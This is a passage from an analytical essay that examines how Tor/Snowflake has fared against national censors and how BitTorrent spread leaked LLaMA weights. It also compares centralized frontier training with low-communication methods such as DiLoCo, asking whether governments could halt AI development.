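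The choice is harder because forbidden traffic is rare. Suppose that 100 connections in a million belong to Snowflake, and that a filter catches all 100 but also wrongly flags one ordinary connection in a thousand. The filter would block about 1,000 ordinary connections to stop those 100, so roughly ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes. Bocovich and colleagues found that real censors prefer simple rules with few false alarms. The censors look for small technical differences between Snowflake and a real video call, and Snowflake's developers remove each difference once they learn of it.

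Snowflake's record in China fits this account. In 2019 the firewall blocked the handful of fixed addresses the system then had, and the problem went away as the pool of volunteers grew. In May 2023 the number of users in China fell by about half for three days and then recovered. But Snowflake had only a few thousand users there at a time, so the government may also have thought it wasn't worth much effort.

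### Russia

On 1 December 2021, some Russian internet providers began blocking most ways of reaching Tor, including Snowflake. Snowflake's developers found what made its traffic distinguishable and released a fix within a few weeks. The average number of simultaneous Snowflake users in Russia rose from about 400 at the start of the month to over 4,000 at the end.

Most of Snowflake's new users in Russia had presumably been connecting to Tor directly or through ordinary bridges, so Tor use there did not grow tenfold. The count also leaves out everyone who gave up. After two more years of growth, Snowflake still had only 1.2% of Tor's users worldwide, a quarter of those using any kind of bridge. About 95% of Tor's users therefore still connected directly.

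Blocking in Russia has since become much more effective. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) attributes the growth of censorship to a long shift from fairly decentralized regulation to central equipment that can filter traffic across the country. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) reports that a newer kind of bridge, which imitates ordinary web traffic, worked well in Russia for months until censors began listing most of these bridges in June 2025. Tor then started giving out their addresses through the messaging app Telegram, where censors have more trouble collecting them in bulk. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) reports that the government was disrupting Telegram too by March 2026.

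The campaign also targets VPNs, services that route a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. Russia's internet regulator had blocked 469 of them by February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). In early April, banking apps failed across much of the country. TechSpot (2026) reported that industry sources had told Bloomberg the VPN crackdown may have been the cause. If they were right, the crackdown caused the kind of damage that is supposed to deter a censor, but it did not deter Russia for long. In September, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) described blocking that was still intensifying.

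### Iran, and the limits of the cost argument

Iran's government severely restricted the internet during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in September 2022. Iranians rose from 1% of Snowflake's users on 20 September to 67% four days later. Their number collapsed early in October because Iran's filters had begun to block a recognizable feature of the software. The developers had written code to disguise this feature long before but had neglected to switch it on. Once they did, the number of Iranian users gradually returned almost to its peak.

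A software fix could not bring a similar recovery in Iran in 2026. In January, the Tor Project's support staff heard that filtering varied unpredictably between providers and regions, and that a few people could connect without a bridge. On 28 February, as war began, the government shut down the internet nationwide except for a limited number of approved services. Users told the Tor Project that most circumvention tools had stopped working. Fifield (2026), in *2026 March update*, reported that the number of Snowflake users fell abruptly, although traffic fell much less. The exact loss is hard to measure because Tor's statistics mistakenly place many Iranian users in the United States. Iran's 2026 shutdown was the longest nationwide shutdown ever recorded by the human rights organization Freedom House, according to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put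 Internet Freedom Under Pressure*.

The cost argument holds only if a filter lets through everything its operators have no reason to block. Resembling a video call helps against such a filter. An allowlist blocks everything except approved services, so even a real video call fails unless it goes through one of them. Russia has also used allowlists for limited periods, and the Tor Project acknowledges in its support report for December 2025 that none of its tools get through at those times. In March 2026 the Russian government also shut down part of the mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg, even though mobile networks carry 50–70% of the country's data.

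These measures are very expensive, which is probably why Russia has limited them in time and place. Iran's government, at war, accepted the expense.

The argument also fails in countries with little internet to damage. Turkmenistan has never had more than a few dozen Snowflake users, and at least twice their number fell suddenly to zero. The country's crude filters block a great deal by accident, but only a small part of the population is online, and the connection is already so poor that further damage hardly matters to the government. Bocovich and colleagues conclude that a censor with few resources can impose blocks whose damage a richer country could not accept.

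### Who keeps the relays running

Tor has more than three times as many relays as when Winter and Lindskog tested it in 2012, so the worldwide network has clearly survived, but it is no longer easy to reach from the countries that block it. Someone in Russia may need to find a working bridge, replace it when the censors discover it, and go without Tor during an internet shutdown.

The network has survived partly because each volunteer needs to contribute so little. Helping takes only a browser and a little bandwidth, so supporters could recruit volunteers in an emergency. The number of Snowflake go-betweens jumped after appeals in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and again that September. BitTorrent has lasted while moving far more data per user, so low bandwidth isn't required for survival, but it makes volunteers much easier to find and replace.

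However, all those browsers relay traffic to very few servers. Snowflake ran on a single bridge until December 2022 and on two in early 2024. Censors abroad gain nothing by blocking these servers, because users never contact them directly, but a court in the host country could order the owners to switch them off. Snowflake can also lose users without any action by a censor, because it needs large commercial services to put users in touch with volunteers. When one of these companies stopped supporting the technique on 1 March 2024, the number of users fell by about 30% almost immediately.

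The relays depend even more on friendly territory. Tor's software chooses relays by a weight that mainly reflects their speed. By this measure, Germany has 30.9% of the network, the Netherlands 19.7% and the United States 13.7%, while the ten largest hosting networks together have 60.3%. Nothing to hide's *Tor relays* reports 126.7 gigabits per second for a single group in the second quarter of 2026, counting traffic in both directions. That is between a twentieth and a tenth of Tor's capacity, depending on whether 1AEO's total also counts both directions.

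Some Western governments have actively supported Tor. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded part of the work on Snowflake. Otherwise, the Tor Project relies on donors (6,490 by its own count) and on people who run relays at their own expense.

If Germany and the Netherlands banned relays, Tor would lose about half of its network by weight, a loss comparable to Bitcoin's in 2021. Replacing the lost relays would be technically easier than moving two million mining machines, because a new relay needs only a rented server in another country. But Tor does not pay relay operators, so it lacks the rewards that drew machines back to Bitcoin, and its recovery would depend on how many people were willing to volunteer. Blocking by China, Iran and Russia has not tested that willingness.

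## BitTorrent and the copying of finished models

BitTorrent is much better evidence than Tor of whether a network can move huge amounts of data and still resist attempts to stop it, because Tor's users need very little bandwidth. At its height, BitTorrent carried a large share of all internet traffic, much of it films and television programs shared without permission, and it has outlasted years of legal action. It is also the closest precedent for the spread of trained models, because a trained model is a file that people can copy like any other.

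### Pieces and hashes

A publisher who puts a large file on an ordinary server has to pay for every download. With BitTorrent, the people downloading the file also upload parts of it to one another, so the publisher may have to send out only one complete copy. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003), by BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, explains how the software cuts the file into pieces of equal size, typically a quarter of a megabyte, and computes a hash of each one. The publisher posts the list of hashes in a small file called a torrent and keeps the complete original online. A peer that holds the whole file is called a seed.

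When a piece arrives, the downloader's software hashes it and compares the result with the hash on the list. If the two differ, the software discards the piece and fetches another copy. If they match, it starts offering the piece to others. Downloaders can therefore take pieces from strangers, in any order, because a hostile peer can waste their bandwidth but can't insert false data into the file.

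However, the hash check confirms only that a download matches its torrent. Somebody can publish a torrent for a fake file, and every piece of the fake will pass. Envisional's *An Estimate of Infringing Use of the Internet* (2011), a study commissioned by the media company NBC Universal, found 139 fakes among the 10,139 most popular torrents on one large public service. Such fakes often come from companies trying to frustrate piracy or from people spreading malicious software.

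### Losing most of the peers

Cohen wrote that peers rarely stay connected for more than a few hours, and often for only a few minutes. If one leaves mid-transfer, the downloader keeps the pieces it already has and requests the rest from another peer. A laptop that has been asleep for a week can resume its download where it stopped, and no other peer has had to wait for it.

A download can stall if the last copy of a piece is lost. Suppose 100 people each hold a random half of a file with 550,000 pieces, and there is no seed. If 70 of them leave, the chance that the remaining 30 all lack a given piece is one in 2^30, or about one in a billion, so they almost certainly still have the whole file between them. If 90 leave, the chance is one in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, and about 540 pieces are missing. Everyone's download then stalls at 99.9% until someone who has the missing pieces comes back.

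The order in which peers fetch pieces reduces this risk. Under a rule called rarest first, a downloader asks for the pieces that the fewest of its peers hold, so scarce pieces get copied before the peers holding them leave. A new downloader starts with a random piece instead, because it needs something to trade and a rare piece would arrive slowly. At the end, the software requests the last missing parts from every peer at once, so that one slow connection can't delay the download.

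*The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008) says that downloaders generally pick pieces at random, a simpler method than rarest first that also keeps peers from all holding the same pieces. When other researchers proposed replacing rarest first, Legout, Urvoy-Keller and Michiardi (2006) defended it with results from real experiments in *Rarest First and Choke Algorithms Are Enough*.

BitTorrent rewards people for uploading with faster downloads. Each peer uploads to a fixed number of others, four by default, and favors those that have recently sent it data fastest. It updates this selection every ten seconds. It also uploads to one peer regardless of what that peer has sent, and picks a new one every 30 seconds, which lets newcomers get started.

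The reward for uploading ends when the download does, and many people disconnect at that point. Of 2.72 million torrents that Envisional examined in December 2010, 48.5% had no seed connected. The downloaders' partial copies may still have added up to the full file in some of those cases. A file lasts on BitTorrent only as long as people want it or someone keeps a copy online.

### Finding the other peers

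A downloader also has to find the people who have the file. BitTorrent originally relied on trackers, which are servers that list the peers sharing each file and send a random selection of them to anyone who asks. A tracker never handles the file, so it needs little bandwidth, but it is a chokepoint. PublicBT, the largest tracker in December 2010, was managing 19.5 million connections. When Envisional looked up the 100 most popular torrents on two popular sites, PublicBT tracked all of them.

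By then BitTorrent had a substitute for the tracker. *DHT Protocol* (Loewenstern and Norberg, 2008) describes a distributed hash table, which spreads the tracker's lists of peers over the users' own machines. Each machine picks a random 160-bit number as its identity. Each torrent also has a 160-bit number, and the machines whose identities are closest to it keep the list of peers for that torrent. To find the distance between two numbers, the software compares them in binary, writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, and reads the result as a binary number. For example, the distance between 0110 and 0101 is 0011, or 3.

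To look up a torrent, a machine asks the closest machines it knows of. Those that know of peers for the torrent send those peers' addresses. The others reply with the eight machines in their records that are closest to the target, and the searcher asks those next, continuing until it can't get any closer. It then adds its own address to the lists it found. Each machine drops from its records any machine that repeatedly fails to answer, so the table repairs itself as people leave.

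BitTorrent's distributed hash table has no owner who could receive a court order. But a first-time user needs the address of at least one working machine, which can come from a tracker or from the torrent itself. The user also has to find the torrent, usually on a website.

Copyright owners have gone after those websites and also users, whose addresses are visible to anyone who joins the download. An early crackdown had a clear but temporary effect. EDUCAUSE's *Crackdown Spurs File-sharing Shift* reports that the research firm CacheLogic found users had moved from BitTorrent to a rival network, eDonkey. TorrentFreak's *BitTorrent Still King of P2P Traffic* describes the opposite movement in 2008, citing a study by the German company ipoque which found that BitTorrent grew and eDonkey lost the most. About a quarter of BitTorrent traffic in that study was encrypted, which made it harder for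 internet providers to recognize and slow down.

### BitTorrent's share of the internet

Nobody can measure all internet traffic, so researchers extrapolate from the networks they can observe. Their estimates of BitTorrent's share differ widely. CacheLogic put it at up to a third before the crackdown. In November 2004, when a figure of 35% was circulating, Marshall Eubanks objected in *BitTorrent is 35% of traffic ?* that BitTorrent made up only about 4.8% of traffic on Internet2, an American research network where file sharing was usually heavy.

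The highest estimates of BitTorrent's share of internet traffic come from ipoque's 2008/2009 study. TorrentFreak summarized them as 27–55% depending on the region, although the regional figures in the same article run from 20% in South America to 57% in Eastern Europe. Envisional estimated 17.9% worldwide in early 2011. CAIDA's *what percentage of traffic on the Internet is peer-to-peer file sharing?* argued that there was far too little data to conclude anything except that the share varied greatly from one connection to another. The share was still very large, since even Envisional's figure is more than a sixth of all traffic.

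The share has since fallen sharply. According to TorrentFreak, the network equipment company Sandvine attributed over 20% of the world's upstream traffic (the data users send) to BitTorrent in 2018. Sandvine's *The Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2024) gives 4% of upstream traffic on fixed connections, and BitTorrent isn't among the ten largest applications by downstream traffic. Sandvine changed its method between the two reports, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025) gives no figure for BitTorrent and attributes a further decline in peer-to-peer traffic mainly to a different program.

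Four percent still amounts to 46 megabytes a day per household. Multiplying that by the 1.4 billion fixed connections that Sandvine counts worldwide gives about 64 million gigabytes a day, or an average of roughly 6,000 gigabits per second, which is more than four times Tor's total capacity. No government has shut the network down, and the decline is probably due to competition from streaming services and cloud storage, which are more convenient for most people.

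### Model weights as files

BitTorrent moved enormous volumes and survived, so volume alone does not make a network fragile. The same is true of copying AI models. A model with 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the download takes

144 billion bytes × 8 bits per byte / 100 million bits per second = 11,520 seconds

or about 3.2 hours. A terabyte, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each, takes about 22 hours.

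The publisher doesn't need a data center either. A home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second can send one full copy of the 144 gigabytes in 5.3 hours. Sending separate copies to a thousand people would take 222 days. If those thousand people use BitTorrent and have similar connections, they pass pieces to each other as the pieces arrive, and could all finish soon after the publisher has sent one full copy.

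Machines training a model together have to keep exchanging data and waiting for one another, whereas someone downloading a finished model transfers it once, and a delay affects nobody else. Reinforcement learning over the internet falls in between, because the network has to send out new weights repeatedly as the model changes.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and torrents of the weights spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

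Together, the four models came to 235 gigabytes. The programmer shawwn also offered them as a direct download in *llama-dl*, and reported fetching all of them in 98 minutes, several times faster than by torrent. BitTorrent's advantage is that it doesn't need a host who could receive a legal demand. GitHub received Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, and applied it to a project and all the copies other users had made of it there, 403 in total.

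The notice did not affect copies on people's own disks. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent within days (U.S. Senate, 2023). They wrote that open models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors" once public.

Meta's rights still restrained people who cared about them. *Runaway LLaMA* reported that Stanford researchers, who had trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions, were withholding its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Others ignored those rights, and as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) pointed out, anyone could now tamper with the model. A torrent's hashes prove that a copy matches what somebody posted, which may not be what Meta trained.

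People can keep a withdrawn model available even without BitTorrent. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

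Many developers now publish their weights deliberately. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. A month later it led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, so it has to take any precautions before then. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

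### The limits of a copy

A copied model stays as it was when its developer saved it. People can still run LLaMA, but it is far behind the open models of 2026. They can also train a copy further, as the Stanford researchers did, with much less computing power than the original training took. That can change how an old model behaves, but it won't make the model as capable as current ones.

Running a copy also takes hardware. A model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least two. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks the file to 36 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. Smaller models need less hardware, and shawwn ran LLaMA on a single card. A terabyte of weights would fill 13 H100s. A government that can't delete the file may still be able to make machines like that hard to buy. But owners can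 run their copies without any contact with one another, so seizing one owner's machines doesn't affect the rest.

The most important limit of BitTorrent is that somebody has to train a model and publish or leak it before others can share it. People used BitTorrent to share films that studios had paid to make, and LLaMA after Meta had paid to train it. If governments stopped developers from training new models, or persuaded them to keep the weights private, people could go on sharing the old models indefinitely but would have no new ones to copy.

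## Frontier training in one data center and across several

Whether governments could stop new models from appearing depends on how companies train them. A few companies train the most capable models, each on machines it owns or rents, usually in one place. Their engineers have become good at keeping a training run going when chips fail, and some of the same methods let a company spread a run over several distant sites. However, being able to tolerate chip failures may not help much against a hostile government.

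### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an old but unusually detailed account of a large training run. The model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on up to 16,384 H100s in one building. At two bytes each, the weights take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one H100. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips also store gradients and running averages of past gradients. Meta therefore split the model, as well as the training text, among the chips, using four methods at once.

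| Method | What it splits | What the chips send one another | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Each large table of weights | Partial results, inside every layer of the model | 8 |
| Pipeline parallelism | The model's 126 layers, into consecutive groups | Each group's output to the next group, and gradients on the way back | 16 |
| Context parallelism | Very long texts | Whatever one part of a text needs to know about the others | 16, in the long-text phase only |
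| Data parallelism | The batch of text | Gradients, at every step | 128, or 8 in the long-text phase |

In the main phase, one replica occupied 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and 128 replicas trained side by side, which makes 16,384.

Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so Meta kept each group of eight chips inside a single server. Replicas can tolerate more delay, so Meta let them communicate across the building's network, where a message could take up to tens of microseconds, about as long as light takes to travel a few kilometers through fiber. Even within the building, the links between groups of 3,072 chips had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all the chips to send at full speed, so Meta arranged the work to keep traffic inside the groups.

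Meta doesn't state how long a step took, but its other figures imply about six seconds. Each step covered 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which makes 39 billion billion operations per step. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 16,384 chips finish that in 5.9 seconds. Each chip then had to share the gradients for its 1/128 of the model, about 3.2 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight, those gradients take up 12.7 gigabytes. Meta's 400-gigabit links could carry that in a quarter of a second, while a home line uploading 60 megabits per second would need 28 minutes.

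### An interruption every three hours

Over 54 days, Meta counted 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones, with an unexpected one every 3.1 hours on average. Faults in the accelerators caused 268 of the unexpected interruptions, or 64%. (Meta's report gives 58.7% because it lists the 148 cases of faulty processors as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.) Software bugs caused another 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

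Individual chips were quite reliable. At this rate, a single chip would interrupt the run about once in 5.8 years. But 16,384 chips were working in step, so one failure could force the whole job to restart. Chips that slowed down without failing were harder to detect.

Meta's software regularly saved the state of the run and restarted from the last save after an interruption. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. With ten times as many equally reliable chips, there would be an interruption about every 18 minutes, and if each recovery still took 15 minutes, the run would make hardly any progress.

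Recovery has improved since then. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a three-month run on 9,600 chips by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which 97% of the time was useful. It also cites 38,236 outright failures over the same period. That would be one every three and a half minutes, so the count probably includes many other jobs.

According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a method Google described in 2025 for its Gemini models can avoid a full restart when a chip fails by dropping the group of chips that contains it and continuing with the others. The whole run must still pause while the software detects the fault and rearranges the work.

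Smaller developers have similar difficulties. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 60 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. When its developers went from 16 servers to 60, training slowed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per chip, and they had to change how the model was split to regain the lost speed.

No strangers take part in runs like these, but a faulty chip can accidentally corrupt training as a hostile participant would. Six of Meta's interruptions came from chips that returned wrong results without reporting an error. In synchronous training, a wrong gradient enters the average and affects every replica. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* explains, ByteDance's software checks for sudden fivefold jumps in the model's error or in the size of the gradients. By the time it detects one, the bad result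 has already affected the training.

### The 5,000-year calculation

Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for training over home connections shows what would happen if developers moved this kind of synchronization to the internet unchanged. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million:

14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million tokens per update ≈ 235,000 updates

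For each update, a machine sends one correction per weight and receives one back, at 32 bits each:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

The whole run then takes 235,000 × 8.3 days, or about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

The calculation leaves out computing time and assumes that every participant can hold the whole model, which takes up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Home connections that send and receive at the same time might halve the transfer time, but it would still be far too long. By the same calculation, the largest model whose replicas could synchronize within ten minutes has about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek V3.

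### What a government can see and order

The chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew up to 700 watts each, or 11.5 megawatts together, not counting cooling and other equipment. Companies have since built much larger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus in Memphis and 240 for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with plans to expand both beyond a gigawatt. At that size, each site would use about as much power as one of the world's largest aluminum smelters.

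Nobody can build such a site secretly. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power, but for a gigawatt they would need something like a large natural gas pipeline. Meta's chips could also make the site's power use change by tens of megawatts in an instant, such as when they all paused to wait for an exchange. Bitcoin miners in China could hide after 2021 because a few machines in a shed are enough to mine. A training site has a power supplier, building permits and neighbors, and a government that wanted to stop it could have the power cut off.

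It may not need to do that, because the company will usually obey an order. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the US directive of June 12 applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

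ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted it on June 30 after a review. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The ban, imposed through a legal document, had cut off all paying customers from two of the world's most capable models for almost three weeks.

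The order concerned the use of finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. But a company can halt a training run at least as easily as it can cut off its customers. Anthropic could withdraw the models because their weights, unlike LLaMA's, had never become public.

### Several sites on private fiber

Few sites can supply several gigawatts of power, so companies have a practical reason to spread training over more than one. They don't need a new training method for this if they can afford a fast enough network. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

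Epoch AI worked out the requirements for a much larger run, which would use 10 gigawatts across 23 sites next to power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model would have 72 trillion weights, and the sites would synchronize after every update, as Meta's replicas did. To finish 1.8 million updates in 100 days, each could take only about five seconds, of which Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second for synchronization.

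A signal crosses the whole network in 24 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time to send the data. To send all the gradients in the remaining time, neighboring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Laying the fiber and buying the switches would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

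Distance alone therefore doesn't prevent even tightly coupled training. The home connection in the 5,000-year calculation is so slow because its capacity is small, and a rich company can buy more capacity. Such a company would also be easier for a government to find, because it would need construction permits in many places and a private cable along public highways. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites for as long as they can get the power, because one site is simpler to run.

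### DiLoCo

Companies and volunteers without a private network have to synchronize less often. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", does this in five steps:

1. Every replica starts from the same weights and keeps a copy of them.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, H. It updates its weights at every step in the ordinary way.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the saved copy. The result is its pseudo-gradient, one number per weight, which records the total change since the last synchronization.
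4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients.
5. The software uses this average to change the saved weights, which is called the outer update. All replicas take the result as their new starting point.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and after H steps is 0.44 on one replica and 0.48 on another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.04. Subtracting that from the starting 0.50 gives 0.46, the same as averaging the two weights directly. DiLoCo's outer update adds momentum, so it also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. A weight that keeps moving in the same direction therefore moves further each time. Google's researchers found that adding momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

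*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) matched the performance of synchronous training on language models, using eight replicas that communicated 500 times less. The method also kept working when machines dropped out or joined during a run.

Distributed training has also worked over the internet. The INTELLECT-1 run trained a model with only 10 billion weights this way. According to Epoch AI, contributors' machines trained independently for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, so they were computing 84% of the time.

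If DeepSeek V3 were trained over home connections, synchronizing every 500 steps instead of every step would reduce the number of synchronizations from 235,000 to 470, and the transfer time from 5,300 years to about 11. Compressing each number from 32 bits to 4 would reduce the transfer time further, to 16 months. Nobody has shown that a model of this size would train well with such long intervals between synchronizations.

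Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how fast a connection such a model would need. With 20 seconds of computing per step, conventional training would need 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy even half the time. DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges would need 1.7 gigabits per second, which a data center can easily get but which is 28 times the speed of the home line.

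DiLoCo also does not reduce communication between the chips within each replica. Meta used 128 H100s for one replica of Llama 3.1 405B, and under DiLoCo those chips would still have to exchange partial results constantly. A participant in a DiLoCo run of that size would therefore need something like a small data center, unless a different method split the replica across home computers.

### The price of more replicas

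Averaging replicas that have diverged loses some of what each has learned. The loss grows with the number of replicas, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use thousands.

Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, with one, two, four and eight replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. With eight replicas, the error in predicting unseen text was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. With two replicas, the largest model did slightly better than in conventional training. Even DiLoCo with a single replica beat conventional training, apparently because the outer update is useful in itself.

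Epoch AI estimates that training with eight replicas takes about 1.5 times as much compute as training with one to reach the same error. If every further eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute by 1.5 again, 10,000 replicas would need about six times the compute of a centralized run, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and small changes in the starting point make a large difference. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to their results in which the error is proportional to

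M^0.0116 / N^0.0985

where M is the number of replicas and N the number of weights. Eight replicas raise the error by 2.4%, and to cancel that out, the model needs 28% more weights. Charles and colleagues increased the training text in proportion to the model, so the compute grows with the square of its size: 1.28² is about 1.6. The same calculation for 10,000 replicas gives almost nine times the compute instead of six.

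The penalty might also turn out to be smaller, because it mostly shrank as the models grew. With four replicas, the extra error fell to 0.26% at 2.4 billion weights and 0.18% at 4 billion, but rose to 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for the two largest models instead of searching for them, which may explain the increase.

None of these experiments used more than eight replicas, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times that. It may not be possible to run the same experiment with 10,000, because DiLoCo divides each batch among the replicas. If they shared Llama 3.1's batch of 16 million tokens, each would get 1,600, less than a fifth of one of Meta's training texts, so the batches would have to be much larger. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than conventional training, but nobody knows whether it would tolerate ones that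 large.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports experiments with 16 replicas and explains part of the difficulty. The replicas' pseudo-gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so much of each one cancels out in the average. The average of M pseudo-gradients of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of the square root of M, so it has a quarter of their length with 16 replicas and would have a hundredth with 10,000.

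Google's researchers corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For a model with 2 billion weights and 16 replicas, the correction raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The same model with eight replicas scored 37.6. The researchers expect larger models and more training to reduce the gap.

A factor of six or nine would matter less to a network with a lot of idle hardware than to a company paying for every chip. It would still make it harder for such a network to catch up with the leading companies, which already have far more chips.

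### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets replicas train without waiting for one another. Each replica, which Google calls a learner, trains continuously and sends its weights to a central program, the synchronizer. The synchronizer combines whatever it has received and sends the result back.

Like an earlier version of DiLoCo, the software synchronizes the model one part at a time while training continues. It divides the model into 24 parts and exchanges one at each step. If a learner fails briefly, the others continue, and the failed learner catches up through later exchanges. After a long absence, it first copies the current state from a healthy learner.

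Training works badly if the synchronizer doesn't wait for other learners at all. In one experiment, Google trained a small model on two generations of its chips that ran at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, they did useful work 84% of the time. When it accepted a single learner's result as soon as it arrived, the learners lost no time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period, in which other learners' results could arrive while training continued, brought the score back up to 37.0, still with no lost time.

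*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, presents several comparisons, some from simulations and others from models that Google trained.

| | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across 8 data centers, 5 billion weights | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second | Simulation |
| Useful work under frequent failures, 1.2 million chips | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
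| Average test score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Trained models |
| Speed across four US regions, 12 billion weights | Less than a twentieth of Decoupled DiLoCo's | About the same as at one site | Real run |

The bandwidth figures assume that each step takes one second and that the chips spend 95% of their time computing. Compression cuts the bandwidth Decoupled DiLoCo needs to a quarter of the uncompressed 3.3 gigabits per second. That is still 14 times what the home line can upload, for a model less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V3.

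The figures for useful work depend on how often chips fail. Google's researchers assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, which they call aggressive. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, interruptions averaged one per chip every 5.8 years. The 27% is also for a system that stops completely whenever anything breaks. Conventional training reaches 58% if the system can drop failed groups of chips, which Google can already do.

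At Meta's failure rate, 1.2 million chips would break down about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. For 150,000 chips, the nearest size below that, Google's model gives 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for conventional training that can drop failed groups. Ten percentage points are still worth a lot of money on a large run, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 88% and 27%.

The real run is better evidence that the method works over long distances. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The learners trained about as fast as they would have in one data center, because each exchange took no longer than a single training step.

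Conventional training over the same connections was more than 20 times slower. Google's paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would have arranged more bandwidth. This caveat doesn't affect the result for Decoupled DiLoCo itself, which needed no special network. But the model was small by the standards of 2026, and Google owned all the machines.

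The method also makes it easier to use whatever chips are available. In another experiment, Google trained with four permanent learners and temporarily added up to twelve more. Training took 38% less time than with the four alone, and the test scores were about the same.

### Failures and orders

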